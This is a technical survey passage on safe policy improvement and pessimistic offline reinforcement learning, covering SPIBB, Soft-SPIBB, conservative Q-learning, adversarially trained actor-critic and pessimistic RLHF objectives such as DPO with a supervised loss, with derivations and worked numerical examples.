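Counting visits works only if states recur. In a simulated helicopter task, the state consists of a continuous position and velocity, so no two records match exactly. Laroche and colleagues therefore used pseudo-counts, in which each recorded use of the same action adds up to one visit depending on how close its state was. They combined these with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the value of each action. For a recorded reward $r$ and next state $s'$, SPIBB-DQN trains the network towards

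$$r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a\ \text{rare}}\pi_b(a|s')\,Q(s',a)\;+\;\Big(\sum_{a\ \text{not rare}}\pi_b(a|s')\Big)\max_{a\ \text{not rare}}Q(s',a)\Big].$$

An ordinary DQN uses the highest estimated value over all actions, including those with almost no data. Copying the baseline where data are scarce instead weights those actions by the baseline's probability of taking them, so overestimating one has less effect on the values of earlier states.

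The helicopter earns up to 10 for landing near a target and −1 if it flies too fast. Over 300 training runs for each setting, the ordinary DQN did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs earned the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline with thresholds of 1 or more, and a higher worst-10% average with thresholds of 8 or more. The reward-adjusted method stayed far below the baseline at every $\kappa$ from 0.001 to 0.1, but a later study with larger values shows that this range was too low. No safety proof covers neural networks or pseudo-counts of this kind.

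### Softening the threshold and estimating the baseline

A fixed threshold treats 19 visits and 20 visits very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget $\epsilon$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)|\le\epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error bound that shrinks as the pair's count grows. Take the earlier example, with errors of 0.1 for the first two actions, 1 for the rare third one, and a budget of 0.21. Moving all of the first action's probability to the second uses 0.1. The remaining 0.11 is enough to move half of the third action's probability as well, which gives (0, 0.9, 0.1). This lies between the answers of strict and relaxed SPIBB.

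The first of two theorems about the algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, limits the loss to at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. It applies if, in every state, the new policy's actions have at least as high an average estimated value as the baseline's, assuming that the baseline takes over afterwards. A single update satisfies this condition. In the 5 × 5 grid, a margin of 0.1 requires $\epsilon=0.005$. By the paper's error formula, moving one percentage point of probability between two actions then requires about 265 visits to each, while moving all the probability from one to the other requires about 2.7 million. Small changes can therefore have a meaningful guarantee with a realistic amount of data, which the fixed threshold doesn't allow.

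The second theorem covers repeated updates, but it also assumes an environment where an action with a small error does not lead on average to states with much larger errors. Its bound grows with the cube of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the experiments, $\epsilon$ was usually between 0.5 and 2, which would make even the first theorem's margin 10 to 40 in the grid. On random environments with strong baselines, a fast approximate version of Soft-SPIBB beat both SPIBB versions in mean performance and safety. Plain batch learning and the reward-adjusted MDP had higher means but were unsafe.

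SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both need the baseline's probabilities, which nobody can write down if the baseline is a group of doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the frequencies in the data instead. If doctors gave drug B to 12 of 100 patients in some state, the estimated baseline gives it 12% of the time. This adds to the margin

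$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories and $\delta'$ an extra error probability, which counts twice in the total. In the 5 × 5 grid, with $\delta'=0.025$, the addition is about 5 for 10,000 trajectories, and it takes 25 million to reduce it to 0.1. Changing the threshold or the budget can't lower it. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as though it had generated the data, although the analyst computes it from those same data.

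Estimating the baseline did less harm in practice. In random finite environments, it even gave slightly better average results than using the true baseline. Simão and colleagues then trained policies on 1,000 helicopter data sets of each size. The baseline's average score was 2.27.

| Method | Share of runs better than the baseline, 3,000 steps of data | Same, 10,000 steps | Mean score, 10,000 steps | Score at the worst 1% mark, 10,000 steps |
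|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | 0.6% | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary DQN | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

The estimated baselines in the table come from a neural network that predicts the recorded action. On the smaller data sets, SPIBB using an estimated baseline did worse than the true baseline in about 42% of runs, so copying an estimate can fail often when data are scarce. Even with the true baseline, SPIBB failed in 7% of runs, more than the 5% that a 95% guarantee would allow. These runs used thresholds of only 1 for the smaller data sets and 3 for the larger ones.

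The reward-adjusted method did much better here than in the original helicopter study. With 10,000 steps, it used $\kappa=1$, ten times the largest value tried before, and had a higher mean score than SPIBB with an estimated baseline. But one run in eight was worse than the baseline, and the worst runs were far below it. With 3,000 steps, it almost always failed.

### Relaxing the remaining assumptions

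SPIBB estimates the outcomes of every state-action pair separately, even when the analyst knows that some pairs have the same transition probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of sliding sideways may be the same on every square. Engelen and colleagues let the analyst declare which pairs share probabilities, without having to know the values, and their method adds up the counts for those pairs. If an action has 10 observations on each of 20 such squares, the method compares the total of 200 with the threshold. The original proof still applies, but only if the declared structure is correct.

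They also remove actions that no optimal policy would take, whatever the probabilities are. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than the worst outcome of another action in the same state, the analyst can delete it without any data. In their experiments, these methods together made safe policy improvement multiple orders of magnitude more data-efficient.

Copying the baseline wherever data are scarce also preserves any dangerous practices it has there. The 2026 work of Galesloot and colleagues on shielding relaxes the assumption that the baseline is safe. A shield restricts the policy to actions whose risk of leading to a dangerous state is acceptably low. The analyst must specify which states are dangerous and estimate the risks from the same limited data.

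*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) drops the requirements of a finite set of states and good data on every action. Delgrange et al. argue that counting state-action pairs is impractical in large problems. Their method learns a compressed representation of the states together with a model of the environment, and measures the model's average error on the states that the current policy visits. It also limits how far each update can change the policy by keeping the ratio of any action's new probability to its old one below $1/\gamma$.

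The resulting theorem has the same form as SPIBB's, with the true gain at least the gain in the model minus an error term. But here the agent keeps collecting data with each new policy and compares that policy with the previous one instead of a fixed baseline. The theorem also assumes that episodes end and that states that are similar in the compressed representation have similar rewards and transitions.

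The bound is again loose for typical values. With $\gamma=0.99$, the ratio must stay below 1.0101, so one update can raise an action's probability from 50% to at most 50.5%. If the largest ratio is 1.005 and episodes last 1,000 steps, an average error of 0.001 in the predicted rewards makes the error term about 300. This exceeds 200, the largest possible difference between discounted returns when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

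The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't enforce the limit strictly. It modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to change action probabilities beyond a set range, by including the model's errors in the quantity that PPO maximizes. Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO that used the same model errors as a separate training loss. The scores don't measure how often an update made a policy worse.

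## How did a test before deployment become a penalty inside the objective?

The reward-adjusted MDP of 2015 combined a penalty on actions that the data covered poorly with a test against the baseline. From 2020, researchers in offline reinforcement learning kept the penalty and dropped the test. They also changed the goal from finding a policy no worse than the baseline to, in most cases, finding one nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well.

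### Ranking options and certifying one

Suppose a baseline is known to be worth 0.50, and the records cover two alternatives. Option B succeeded in 3 of 4 trials and option C in 116 of 200. For $n$ trials with outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's one-sided 95% lower bound is the mean minus $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$:

| Option | Trials | Mean | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | value known | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
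| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| C | 200 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

An analyst who picks the highest mean picks B. Ranking the two alternatives by their lower bounds puts C first. But a safety test keeps the baseline, because 0.49 is below 0.50. With the same mean, C would need 235 trials to pass. (The less strict normal approximation gives C a bound of about 0.52 and lets it pass at once.)

The ranking shows which alternative has the better evidence, and the test shows whether that evidence justifies a change. They lead to the same decision if the ranking includes the baseline at its known value. Many offline learners don't know that value and have to estimate it from the same records. If the baseline's 0.50 were an average over 50 trials, its lower bound would be 0.33, and C would rank above it and replace it.

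The ranking does have a guarantee of its own. Write $r(a)$ for an option's true value, $\hat r(a)$ for its estimate and $b(a)$ for its margin, and suppose that every estimate is within its margin in both directions. If $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound, then for any option $a$,

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a)-b(a) \;\ge\; r(a)-2b(a).$$

The choice therefore loses at most $2b(a)$ compared with $a$, however uncertain the other options are. For this to hold with 95% probability for both alternatives and in both directions, the margins must grow to 0.74 for B and 0.10 for C. With that probability, the choice is then at most 0.21 worse than C. The limit for B is 1.48, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. This is what "competes with well-covered policies" means. The guarantee does not imply that C is worth at least 0.50.

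### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, assumes $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a),$$

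and cuts the result off at zero and at the largest return still possible. The policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and that value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$. The penalty $\Gamma_h$ must be at least as large as the error in the first two terms for every state, action and step at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The penalty comes from research on exploration. A learner that can act in its environment often adds a bonus to uncertain actions, so that it tries them and collects data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline learner cannot collect new data, so pessimistic algorithms subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead. The survey also describes pessimistic Q-learning, which subtracts the penalty without modeling the transitions.

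To see why the penalty works, let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ falls short of the true expected reward plus the true expected value of $\hat V_{h+1}$ at the next state. The estimate is off by at most $\Gamma_h$ in either direction and the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma_h$, so $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. For any comparison policy $\pi$, the loss splits into three parts:

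$$\rho(\pi)-\rho(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{comparison path}}-\underbrace{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{learned path}}+\underbrace{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{choice of action}},$$

where $\hat Q_h(s,\pi)$ is the average of $\hat Q_h$ over the actions of $\pi$. The last part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. The middle part only reduces the loss, because $\iota_h$ is never negative. What remains is

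$$\rho(\pi)-\rho(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation runs over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits, so uncertainty elsewhere adds nothing to the bound.

Without the penalty, the middle part is the problem, because the same data determine both $\hat\pi$ and the errors. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, which is the optimizer's curse extended over many steps.

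The bound compares the learned policy with the optimal policy, but its derivation never uses optimality, so it also holds for the baseline. If the penalty averages 0.01 per step along the baseline's path and there are 20 steps, then on a scale from 0 to 20 the learned policy is at most 0.4 worse than the baseline, which is twice the total penalty. This has the form of $\zeta$-approximate safe policy improvement. The margin is small when the baseline generated the records, because the records then cover its path best. But the algorithm returns its policy however large the margin is, even if it exceeds 20.

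Jin and colleagues derive a valid penalty for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. With $K$ trajectories of $H$ steps that cover the optimal path well, the loss is at most about $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, times a constant and a logarithm, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors of $d$ and $H$. These factors are large even in small problems. For a grid with 100 state-action pairs ($d=100$) and 20 steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require about 160 billion trajectories, even if the constant and the logarithm were both 1.

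### Coverage of one policy or of all

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, summarize coverage in a single number. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of such pairs in the data. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is

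$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

and the all-policy coefficient is the largest $C^\pi$ over all policies. In the hospital that gave drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, the old protocol has a coefficient of 1. Always giving A has a coefficient of 1.1 and always giving B has one of 10. If the hospital also stocks a drug C that nobody ever prescribed, the all-policy coefficient is infinite, but the other three numbers stay the same.

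For a single decision with $N$ records and $|A|$ options, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the option with the highest lower bound is worse than a comparison option by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, provided that $N$ is not too small. With 10,000 patients, three drugs and 95% confidence, the pessimistic choice is at most 0.05 worse than always giving A and 0.15 worse than always giving B. The bound says nothing about drug C. An algorithm whose guarantee depends on the all-policy coefficient would have no guarantee here even in comparison with A. Barla and colleagues draw the same distinction for preference data.

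The difference also affects which option each algorithm chooses. In one of Rashidinejad and colleagues' examples, the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other option gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose 910 of 1,000 records use the best option and the other 90 each try a different option once. At least one of those 90 trials almost certainly gave 1, so picking the highest mean selects a bad option, whose expected reward is 0.25 lower than the best option's. Picking the highest lower bound selects the best option, because its lower bound is about 0.43 and that of every option tried once is below zero. As in the SPIBB grid experiment, more data does not necessarily help the method that picks the highest mean.

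### An objection to pessimism

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) questions whether theory favours pessimism. It studies rules that score each option using only that option's data, then adjust the score for uncertainty downwards (pessimistic), upwards (optimistic) or not at all (greedy). When the number of trials of each option is fixed, a wide range of these rules, including some of all three kinds, come within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(kn)}$ of the best possible worst-case loss, where $k$ is the number of options and $n$ the amount of data. The paper concludes that this criterion, minimax optimality, is too weak to separate the rules and that researchers need a finer one.

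Options B and C show why. If B is really worth 0.3, the greedy rule loses 0.28 by choosing it over C. If B is really worth 0.9, the pessimistic rule loses 0.32 by choosing C instead. The worst case is taken over all possible values, which include both of these situations, so each rule does badly in one of them.

Rashidinejad and colleagues' framework suggests a reply, although their paper appeared a month earlier. They take the worst case only over problems in which the data cover the best option well. This excludes problems where the rarely tried option is excellent, but keeps those where it only looks excellent. The greedy rule can then lose a constant amount no matter how much data there is, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$.

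That reply assumes that a reasonable policy collected the data. As in the SPIBB experiments, an option's rarity suggests poor quality when a reasonable policy made the choices, but not when a random one did. Another justification, which needs no such assumption, is to require only that the learner compete with the policies it has good data on. The inequality for $\hat a$ guarantees this even if the data cover the best option badly. This guarantee is weaker, but it may be what a user wants if their main fear is replacing a good baseline with a bad policy.

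Pessimism isn't always the best rule, even when the records cover the best option well. If more than half of the records use the best option, an analyst can pick the most common one. When the best option makes up 80% of 100 records, the expected loss from this rule is below one billionth. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty gets the best rate both in this case and when the best option is less common. As the penalty grows, their pessimistic rule approaches picking the most common option, and as the penalty shrinks to zero, it approaches picking the option with the highest average reward in the records. With at least two contexts, such as two groups of patients, this conflict disappears, and the pessimistic rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors at every level of coverage. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the same holds for longer sequences of decisions.

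### Conservative Q-learning

All these results need a reliable measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a neural network. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid measuring it directly. Their method fits a value function $Q$ by minimizing its usual prediction error plus the term

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s,\pi)-Q(s,\pi_b)\big],$$

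which lowers the values of actions that the new policy takes more often than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. With a large enough $\alpha$, the new policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value with high probability, although the estimates for individual actions can still be too high.

For a finite problem, Kumar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy maximizes its return in the estimated model minus a penalty:

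$$\max_\pi\;\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(s)\big],\qquad D(s)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1.$$

The sum in $D$ is the average squared importance ratio, which controls the variance of importance sampling. In the hospital, always giving B has $D=9$ and a half-and-half protocol has $D\approx1.8$. If the data correctly show recovery rates of 40% on A and 70% on B, then with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0$ the best policy gives B to 37% of patients. That share is the same with a hundred records as with a million, because $D$ measures distance from the behaviour policy and not the number of trials. The user therefore has to lower $\alpha$ as data accumulate, and Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there are more data.

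Their safe-improvement theorem has the same structure as the one for SPIBB, with the behaviour policy as the baseline. The margin $\zeta$ is again a sampling-error term minus the predicted gain. The error term shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state and grows with $\sqrt{D+1}$. The predicted gain is at least $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $D$, because the behaviour policy incurs no penalty and the new policy must score at least as high after its penalty is subtracted. A larger $\alpha$ does not necessarily make $\zeta$ smaller, because it also holds the new policy closer to the baseline, which reduces $D$.

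The theorem assumes that the optimizer solves the penalized problem exactly. It also compares the new policy with the action frequencies in the data, not with the true behaviour policy. The practical algorithm uses neural networks and a variant of the penalty, and it either tunes $\alpha$ automatically or fixes it in advance. It never computes $\zeta$ or falls back on the baseline when $\zeta$ is too large.

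### Pessimism relative to the baseline

If a user sets a pessimistic penalty badly, the learned policy can be worse than the baseline. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove most of this dependence on the penalty's setting with relative pessimism, which ranks each policy by its worst-case advantage over the behaviour policy. Robust baseline regret uses the same kind of comparison, but takes the worst case over models of the environment instead of value functions $f$.

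Define the apparent advantage of $\pi$ over the recorded actions as

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],$$

and let $E(\pi,f)$ be the mean squared error of $f$ as a prediction of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For each policy, the algorithm finds the function $f^\pi$ that minimizes $L(\pi,f)+\beta E(\pi,f)$. This function makes the policy look as bad as possible without fitting the data too poorly. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the highest $L(\pi,f^\pi)$.

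The proof of safety compares $f^\pi$ with the policy's true value function $Q^\pi$:

$$(1-\gamma)\big[\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_b)\big]=L(\pi,Q^\pi)+\beta E(\pi,Q^\pi)\ge L(\pi,f^\pi)+\beta E(\pi,f^\pi)\ge L(\pi,f^\pi).$$

The equality follows from a standard identity for the difference between two policies and from $E$ being zero for the true value function. The first inequality holds because $f^\pi$ is the minimizer, and the second because $E$ is never negative. So $L(\pi,f^\pi)$ is a lower bound on the true advantage. For the behaviour policy, $L$ is zero whatever $f$ is, because the recorded actions came from that policy. The chosen policy scores at least as high, so it cannot be worse than the behaviour policy.

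The argument works for every $\beta\ge0$. At $\beta=0$ the algorithm ignores the rewards and imitates the recorded behaviour. A larger $\beta$ lets it use the rewards to do better. The argument fails for absolute pessimism, which ranks policies only by a lower estimate of their value, because the baseline's estimate can be too low by an amount that depends on the penalty.

This result assumes unlimited data, a class of functions that contains the true value function of every candidate, and a class of policies that contains the behaviour policy. With $N$ records, the new policy may be worse than the behaviour policy by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, plus a term proportional to $\beta/N$ and an optimization error. Competing with other well-covered policies requires setting $\beta$ proportional to $N^{2/3}$, and the error then shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes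 a thousand times as much data.

On one data set from a simulated hopping robot, the practical version beat the behaviour policy for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, whereas absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow band. Cheng and colleagues report median scores above the behaviour policy's on 16 of 24 benchmark data sets, using the best saved version of each policy and a $\beta$ chosen by running policies in the simulator. The other eight data sets came from human demonstrations of a robot hand, or partly from copies of those demonstrations, and every method they compared did worse than the behaviour policy on them. In one task with a pen, the demonstrations scored 208 and the best version of their algorithm scored 79. They suspect that their policy class did not contain the human behaviour, which would violate a condition of the theorem.

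The same data sets also show why the choice of baseline matters. On the human pen task, Kumar and colleagues reported scores of 38 and 56 for the two versions of conservative Q-learning, and 34 for behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions. Both versions beat cloning, but all three scores are far below the 208 achieved by the people who supplied the data.

### Descent or resemblance

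The clearest link to the older work is in the conservative Q-learning paper. Kumar and colleagues say that their safe-improvement result follows the lines of the two main SPIBB theorems, and they compare their bound with Petrik and colleagues' bound. They also mention high-confidence policy improvement, which they say offers safety guarantees but tends to be conservative.

Cheng and colleagues cite the SPIBB paper for the goal of safe policy improvement. They say that SPIBB achieves robust improvement in small finite problems but loses its guarantee when extended to neural networks. For their objective, they acknowledge two other sources, an earlier method based on absolute pessimism and conservative Q-learning, whose penalty has the same form as $L$. The objective's resemblance to robust baseline regret is therefore better described as a similarity of argument than as direct influence, though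 indirect influence is possible because the conservative Q-learning paper cites the work on robust baseline regret.

The documented source of the penalty in pessimistic value iteration is the exploration bonus. Jin and colleagues present their penalty as a bonus with its sign reversed, although their method closely resembles the reward-adjusted MDP, since both subtract an error radius and both proofs show that the penalized value cannot be too high. They cite SPIBB as one of several methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, a restriction they say their own method doesn't need. Rashidinejad and colleagues likewise list SPIBB and its soft version among earlier conservative methods, and describe their own algorithm as similar in design to that of Jin and colleagues.

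Before 2020, Laroche and colleagues had already called their safe policy improvement algorithms pessimistic, "the flip side of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*". The later papers adopted the theorem with a margin $\zeta$ and the goal of matching the baseline, but none of the four algorithms described here includes a held-out safety test or can return No Solution Found.

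## How do pessimistic RLHF objectives account for errors in the learned reward?

In RLHF, the data contain people's choices between responses but no rewards, so a pessimistic learner has to work out how wrong a reward inferred from those choices could be. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, did this for rewards that are linear in known features. Their calculation doesn't apply to neural networks, so later methods use substitutes, such as an extra loss term or the disagreement among several models.

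### A margin of error for a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues describe each pair of prompt $x$ and response $y$ by a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. In a language model, the features can be the values the network computes just before its last layer. There are 4,096 of these values in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3, according to the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues.

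Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between feature vectors. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights estimated from $n$ comparisons, and write $\Delta_i = \phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')$ for the difference between the two responses in comparison $i$. The matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

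$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le f^2,\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible, $B$ is a limit on the length of $\theta^*$, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The factor $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The algorithm scores each policy by its lowest value over the ellipsoid, which is

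$$\hat J(\pi)=(\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi-v)},$$

and returns the policy with the highest score. $\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $v$ is a fixed reference vector. The first term is the estimated reward relative to $v$, and the second is the penalty. The square root is the length of $\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi-v$ in the inverse-covariance norm, which is large in directions where the compared responses rarely differed.

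Suppose there are two features, detail and humour. Of 1,000 compared pairs, 990 differ by 1 in detail only and 10 differ by 1 in humour only. One policy raises average detail by 1 above $v$ and has a norm of about 1. Another raises average humour by 1 and has a norm of about 10. If the estimated weights are 0.6 for detail and 0.9 for humour, and $f=0.05$, the policies score $0.6 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.55$ and $0.9 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.40$. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses the policy that adds detail, although humour has the higher estimated weight.

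The formula needs $v$ because comparisons show only differences in reward, not the weight of a feature that all responses to a prompt share. In an example from the 2023 paper, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). With $v=0$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the first response has a norm of about 100, nearly all of it from the shared feature. With $v=(1,0)$, its norm is about 1. Subtracting $v$ shifts every policy's estimated reward by the same amount, so it affects the ranking of policies only through the penalties. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

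Their theorem limits the loss relative to any comparison policy to a constant times $f$ times that policy's norm, so for a given $f$ the limit depends only on how well the data cover that policy. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The bound is still loose for language models. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, $f$ is about 1 even if $C=1$ and $\lambda$ is negligible, so a policy with a norm of 1 has a margin of about 1, which is half the reward range.

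Larger rewards make the bound much worse, because $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. When one response is far better than another, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. $1/\gamma$ is about 5 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 150 when they lie between −5 and 5. The wider range requires roughly 870 times as many comparisons for the same $f$.

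### When the best-fitting reward fails

Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy based on the best-fitting reward can do badly however many comparisons there are. In their example, one prompt has four possible responses and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). All comparisons but one are between responses A and B, and the remaining one is between B and C. B is worse than C but still has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. The table gives the estimates when B wins, for 100,000 comparisons, $v=0$ and an illustrative $f$ of $10/\sqrt n$:

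| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 10 | −8.5 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 10 | −8.6 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

After B's lucky win, the fit sets the first weight as high as the limit on $\theta$ allows. A then has the highest estimate, so choosing by estimate selects A, which is 1.0 worse than D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because those two responses share the first feature. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 for any amount of data.

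The penalty on A and B also stays near 10, because their norm grows as fast as $f$ shrinks. The penalty on D shrinks, because comparing A with B measures the second weight, which is the only one D uses. With fewer than 10,000 comparisons, D's penalty would exceed its estimated reward, and the learner would choose C and lose only 0.1.

D has the highest pessimistic score although no annotator compared it with anything. The learner can extrapolate this way only because it assumes a linear reward with fixed features, whereas developers usually keep adjusting the features while they train the reward model. Zhu and colleagues also analyze nonlinear rewards, but their error bound then contains a curvature term that doesn't shrink with more data. They say their algorithm may not be directly implementable with a neural network, and suggest heuristics such as conservative Q-learning or the KL penalty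 that RLHF already uses. Even in the linear case, the user has to choose $v$ and $\lambda$. The theory doesn't give a value for $C$, so in practice the user also has to choose the strength of the penalty.

### A supervised loss as a pessimistic penalty

Most of the later methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and solving this for the reward gives

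$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. DPO therefore puts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward and adjusts the policy until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

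The DPO loss controls only the relative probabilities of the two compared responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, which have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data contain one comparison, in which the annotator preferred a to b. The loss is lowest when b has zero probability, no matter how the policy divides the rest between a and c. A policy that gives c half the time therefore fits the data as well as one that always gives a. Training can even lower the probability of the preferred response. If a fell from 45% to 20% and b from 45% to 1%, the loss would improve while c rose to 79%.

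Adding the supervised loss $-\log\pi(a)$ removes this freedom, because it is lowest when the policy always gives a. Developers had already combined the two losses. Liu and colleagues derive the combination from a pessimistic objective in which an imagined adversary chooses the reward function:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y^0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

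The response $y$ comes from the new policy and $y^0$ from a baseline policy, whose reward plays the same role as Zhu and colleagues' reference vector. The loss $\mathcal L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons. The adversary chooses $r$ to make the new policy look bad, but rewards that contradict the data increase $\mathcal L$. This trade-off replaces the ellipsoid, much as in the relative pessimism of Cheng and colleagues. The parameter $\eta$ controls how far the adversary can depart from the best fit.

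If the maximum and minimum can change places, the problem becomes much simpler. For any given reward, the best policy is the one from the DPO formula, and it achieves a value of $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's reward, written in terms of that policy, cancels $Z(x)$. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\min_\pi\;\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y^0}\big[-\log\pi(y^0|x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

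The first term is the supervised loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. They argue that changing $\beta$ in DPO can't have the same effect, because $\beta$ alters only the size of the training step for each pair, while the supervised term also alters its direction.

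Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a condition on the set of candidate reward functions. The condition holds if the average of any two candidates is also a candidate, as with linear rewards. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't satisfy it, so the guarantee for the practical method doesn't cover the models that developers train.

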